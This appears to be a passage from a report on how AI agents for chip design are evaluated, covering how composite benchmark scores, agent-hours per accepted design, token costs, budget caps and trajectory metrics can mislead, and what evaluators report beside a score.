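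All these variants multiply the components. A weighted sum of the average component scores gives roughly 92 for the human, 64 for Nova-SI and 47 for GPT-6 Astra. The order is the same, but Nova-SI's lead over GPT-6 Astra shrinks from 27 points to about 18. GLM-5.3 moves slightly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, which led by almost 4 points under the product.

The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact formula. It could still depend on the chip, since the study tests only one design, which Nova-Silicon had while developing its agent. Tool access was also unequal. Nova-SI used a specialized pipeline without feedback from the evaluation flow, while the general agents in Codex and similar harnesses could run that flow and revise their layouts. The lack of feedback was a handicap for Nova-SI, but it is unclear how that compares with the advantage of having the chip during development.

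As with AnalogLayoutWorld, Nova-Silicon was testing its own product. 机器之心 reports that investors had put several hundred million yuan into the company within five months of its founding. The design and the code are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The study shows that Nova-SI can produce usable starting points for this chip, though they are still well short of the engineer's. A buyer with a different chip can't rely on the 1.9-fold advantage.

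The human score also needs careful interpretation. It comes from a placement an engineer made earlier, under conditions the team could not fully match, and nobody recorded how long the placement took.

### AIChipBench's overall score

AIChipBench has one track for building correct decoders and another for speeding them up. Wang and colleagues multiply the results:

score = 100 · (average acceptance rate over 12 tasks) · (average improvement rate over 4 decoders)

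This is roughly the percentage chance that an agent succeeds at both if it makes one attempt at a random task from each track. The last column of the table shows the plain average of the two rates.

| Agent, in MathCode | Accepted | Improved | Score | Score after routing | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.2% | 47.9% | 25.0 | 22.8 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4% | 39.3% | 24.5 | 23.7 | 50.8 |
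| GPT-6 Astra | 52.4% | 32.0% | 16.8 | 14.9 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1% | 28.9% | 16.5 | 15.6 | 43.0 |

The acceptance rates here weight each task equally. They are slightly higher than the shares of all attempts that were accepted (48.3% to 61.2%), because the tasks with the most attempts are harder than average.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are clearly ahead of the other two agents. Wang and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting the instances of every task into two halves, 200 times. These two agents ranked on top in both halves of all 200 splits. When they shuffled the agents' results within each instance, which removes any real difference between the agents, the same two agents led both halves in only 17% of splits. The test covers new instances of the same tasks, so it doesn't show that the order would hold for other hardware.

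The order within each pair has no such support. Replacing the product with a plain average reverses the order in both pairs, as does using the clock speeds the designs reached after routing.

The overall score can also mislead a buyer who needs only one of the two skills. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks last overall but second on the correctness track, where its lead over Fable 5.1 is statistically significant. For a team that wants new decoders built, Opus 5.5 is a better choice than Fable 5.1. Even within one skill, the ranking depends on the tasks. In a separate experiment on a single small decoder, Fable 5.1 had 445 of 864 attempts accepted, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader on the correctness track, had 385.

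### What an accepted design costs

A failed attempt costs money too, so the useful measure is

hours per accepted design = total hours of all attempts / number of accepted designs

Suppose an agent makes four attempts that take 4, 6, 8 and 12 hours, and only the 6-hour attempt is accepted. The total is 30 agent-hours for one accepted design, because the rejected attempts count too. If none is accepted, agent-hours per accepted design is undefined, and the evaluator should report the total hours and zero successes.

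On AIChipBench's correctness track, the four agents needed between 23.9 and 31.4 agent-hours per accepted design. Building a full-size decoder without a working accelerator to start from took between 46 and 184 agent-hours.

These averages do not predict how long an agent would need to solve a particular task by retrying it. If every attempt takes 5 hours, and an agent always solves half of the tasks and never the other half, its average is 10 hours per accepted design, but no amount of retrying would solve a task from the second half. The average also depends on how strict the tests are. If a third of the accepted designs later turned out to be faulty, each correct one would have taken 1.5 times as many hours. Agent-hours also leave out the time engineers spend reviewing the results.

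### Tokens and tool hours

Token counts can point the wrong way when they combine input and output. In the floorplanning study, Nova-SI used an average of 36 million tokens per layout and GPT-6 Astra 131 million. But nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's were input, while Nova-SI wrote about 25 times as many output tokens:

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost at $1 per million input and $5 per million output | Same, with 90% off input |
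|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-SI | 20.3 million | 15.8 million | $99 | $81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 130.7 million | 0.6 million | $134 | $16 |

The prices are invented, but model companies commonly charge more for output and give large discounts on input that repeats earlier parts of a conversation. With such a discount, the agent that uses more tokens becomes the cheaper one. Real prices also differ between models, and Nova-SI runs on the company's own computers. An evaluator should report new input, repeated input and output tokens separately, with their prices on the day of the test.

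Input token counts grow large because the model has to read long tool logs. Li and colleagues counted 5.84 million input tokens for the ten complete flows in PDAGENT-BENCH. The largest design used 1.62 million tokens and 192 calls to the model, while three small ones used fewer than 180,000 tokens each. The average per design therefore depends heavily on which designs are in the benchmark.

Tool time is a separate cost, which evaluators usually measure in core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for one hour). The floorplanning study lists 22.5 core-hours per layout for Nova-SI and 30.8 for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures aren't comparable, since Nova-SI's covers only the evaluation after submission, while GPT-6 Astra's includes the tools it ran during its work. Licences for commercial EDA tools can cost more than the processors, so the total should include the number of licences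 and how long each is in use.

### Token ROI

Token ROI is a single efficiency figure that relates the quality of the design to the agent's runtime and cost. In the PicoRV32 study by Deng and colleagues, it differed between agents by a factor of up to 141.

Since those agents had made similar progress, almost all of the difference must come from runtime and cost. The two often rise together, because an agent that runs more rounds takes longer and uses more tokens. If a ratio divides by both, an agent that takes 12 times as long and costs 12 times as much looks 144 times worse. The ratio may therefore overstate the difference in what a customer would pay.

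Efficiency ratios also give high values to cheap failures. An agent that scores 30 points for $1 gets 30 points per dollar, while one that finishes the layout and scores 90 for $10 gets 9. A team that needs a finished chip would choose the second. It makes more sense to set a minimum quality and then compare costs among the agents that reach it.

### Optimization Trajectory Quality

Optimization Trajectory Quality (OTQ), Wong's measure for IC-Atlas, takes into account when an agent achieved its results:

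1. The evaluator checks the agent's design at several checkpoints and notes the best verified quality so far.
2. It plots this quality against the share of the CPU work done, from 0 to 1, and calculates the area under the curve.
3. It reduces the area according to the share of checkpoints at which the design passed the checks.

In an invented example, agent A reaches a quality of 80 after a quarter of the work and then stops improving. Agent B has no valid design until three quarters of the work is done, but then reaches 90. The areas under their quality curves are 0.75 · 80 = 60 for A and 0.25 · 90 = 22.5 for B, so A is far ahead even though B delivers the better design. If OTQ is the area multiplied by the share of checkpoints at which the design passed, and A's design passed at half of them, A's OTQ is 30.

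OTQ suits a team that may have to stop a run early. It is less suitable when only the final design matters, because it penalizes an agent for temporarily breaking its design with a risky change, even if the agent kept a working copy. CPU work also excludes the language model's computation, which runs on other hardware. IC-Atlas reports the quality of the delivered design separately, and a team that can let the run finish should look at that first.

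### How a budget cap changes the result

Every cost figure depends on when the evaluator stops the agent. In AIChipBench's experiment on one small decoder, Wang and colleagues scaled the limits on time, tool calls and output tokens together. The table gives the acceptance rates, each based on 288 attempts.

| Decoding steps that had to be right | Standard budget | 1.5 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
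| 1 | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 64.6% | 74.3% |
| 8 | 56.3% | 68.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 58.7% |

The larger budget made no real difference on the easiest version but added 19 points on the hardest. With half the standard budget, at most about 1% of the attempts at sixteen steps succeeded. More than half succeeded with three times that budget, so a reader who saw only the low-budget result might wrongly conclude that agents can't do the task.

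Many of the agents that hit a resource limit may have been close to finishing. Of the 1,888 attempts on the main correctness track, 322 ended at the time limit, 105 at the limit on tool calls and 62 at the token limit. Wang and colleagues looked at 43 attempts on three of the tasks that ended at one of these limits. In 39 of them, either the design had no error in its stored values or the agent had already repaired the error. In one of these attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found such an error 2.9 hours in and had repaired it by 4.3 hours, but it hit the six-hour limit before submitting.

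Under a time limit, an agent's score also depends on the speed of the evaluator's computers. One full round of tests and synthesis on the 0.8-billion-parameter decoder takes 162 minutes, so a 12-hour attempt allows only four full rounds. On faster machines, the same agent would complete more rounds and probably score higher. Evaluators should therefore describe the hardware along with the time limit.

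The choice of cap can also change a ranking. In the MicroEvo comparison, the method with a language model led after 20 simulations but not after 45.

The best budget for an evaluation is the one the team would allow in practice. If the team doesn't know that budget yet, the evaluator can run the agents with a generous limit, record when each acceptable design appeared, and plot the success rate against time and money. The plot only approximates the results under a shorter limit, because an agent told it has less time may work differently.

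### What to report beside the score

A design's total score can rise while one important measure gets much worse. In one floorplanning run, GLM-5.3-Flash widened a passage between macros from 60 to 199 micrometres to relieve congestion, and its score rose from 6.36 to 10.93. In one of the operating conditions tested, the total negative slack between registers improved from −37,357 to −1,364 nanoseconds. But the worst path from a register to a memory went from 4.1 to 7.7 nanoseconds too slow, a change that an engineer would want to know about but couldn't see from the total score.

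A score can also fall when an agent makes a necessary correction. In another run, GPT-6.1 Sol's score dropped from 43.37 to 29.52 after the model reported repairing a layout that had changed the allowed cell positions.

Anyone who publishes a single score should therefore report its components alongside it, in their original units, for every run. The components are the pass rate at each gate; the slack, power, area and congestion of the designs that passed; and the number of attempts that failed or ran out of budget. Costs should go in separate columns, with a note on what they include. Readers with other priorities can then apply their own weights.

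The evaluator should also choose the formula before seeing any results, because trying several and keeping one can unintentionally favour an agent. If two reasonable formulas rank the agents differently, the evaluator should report a tie.
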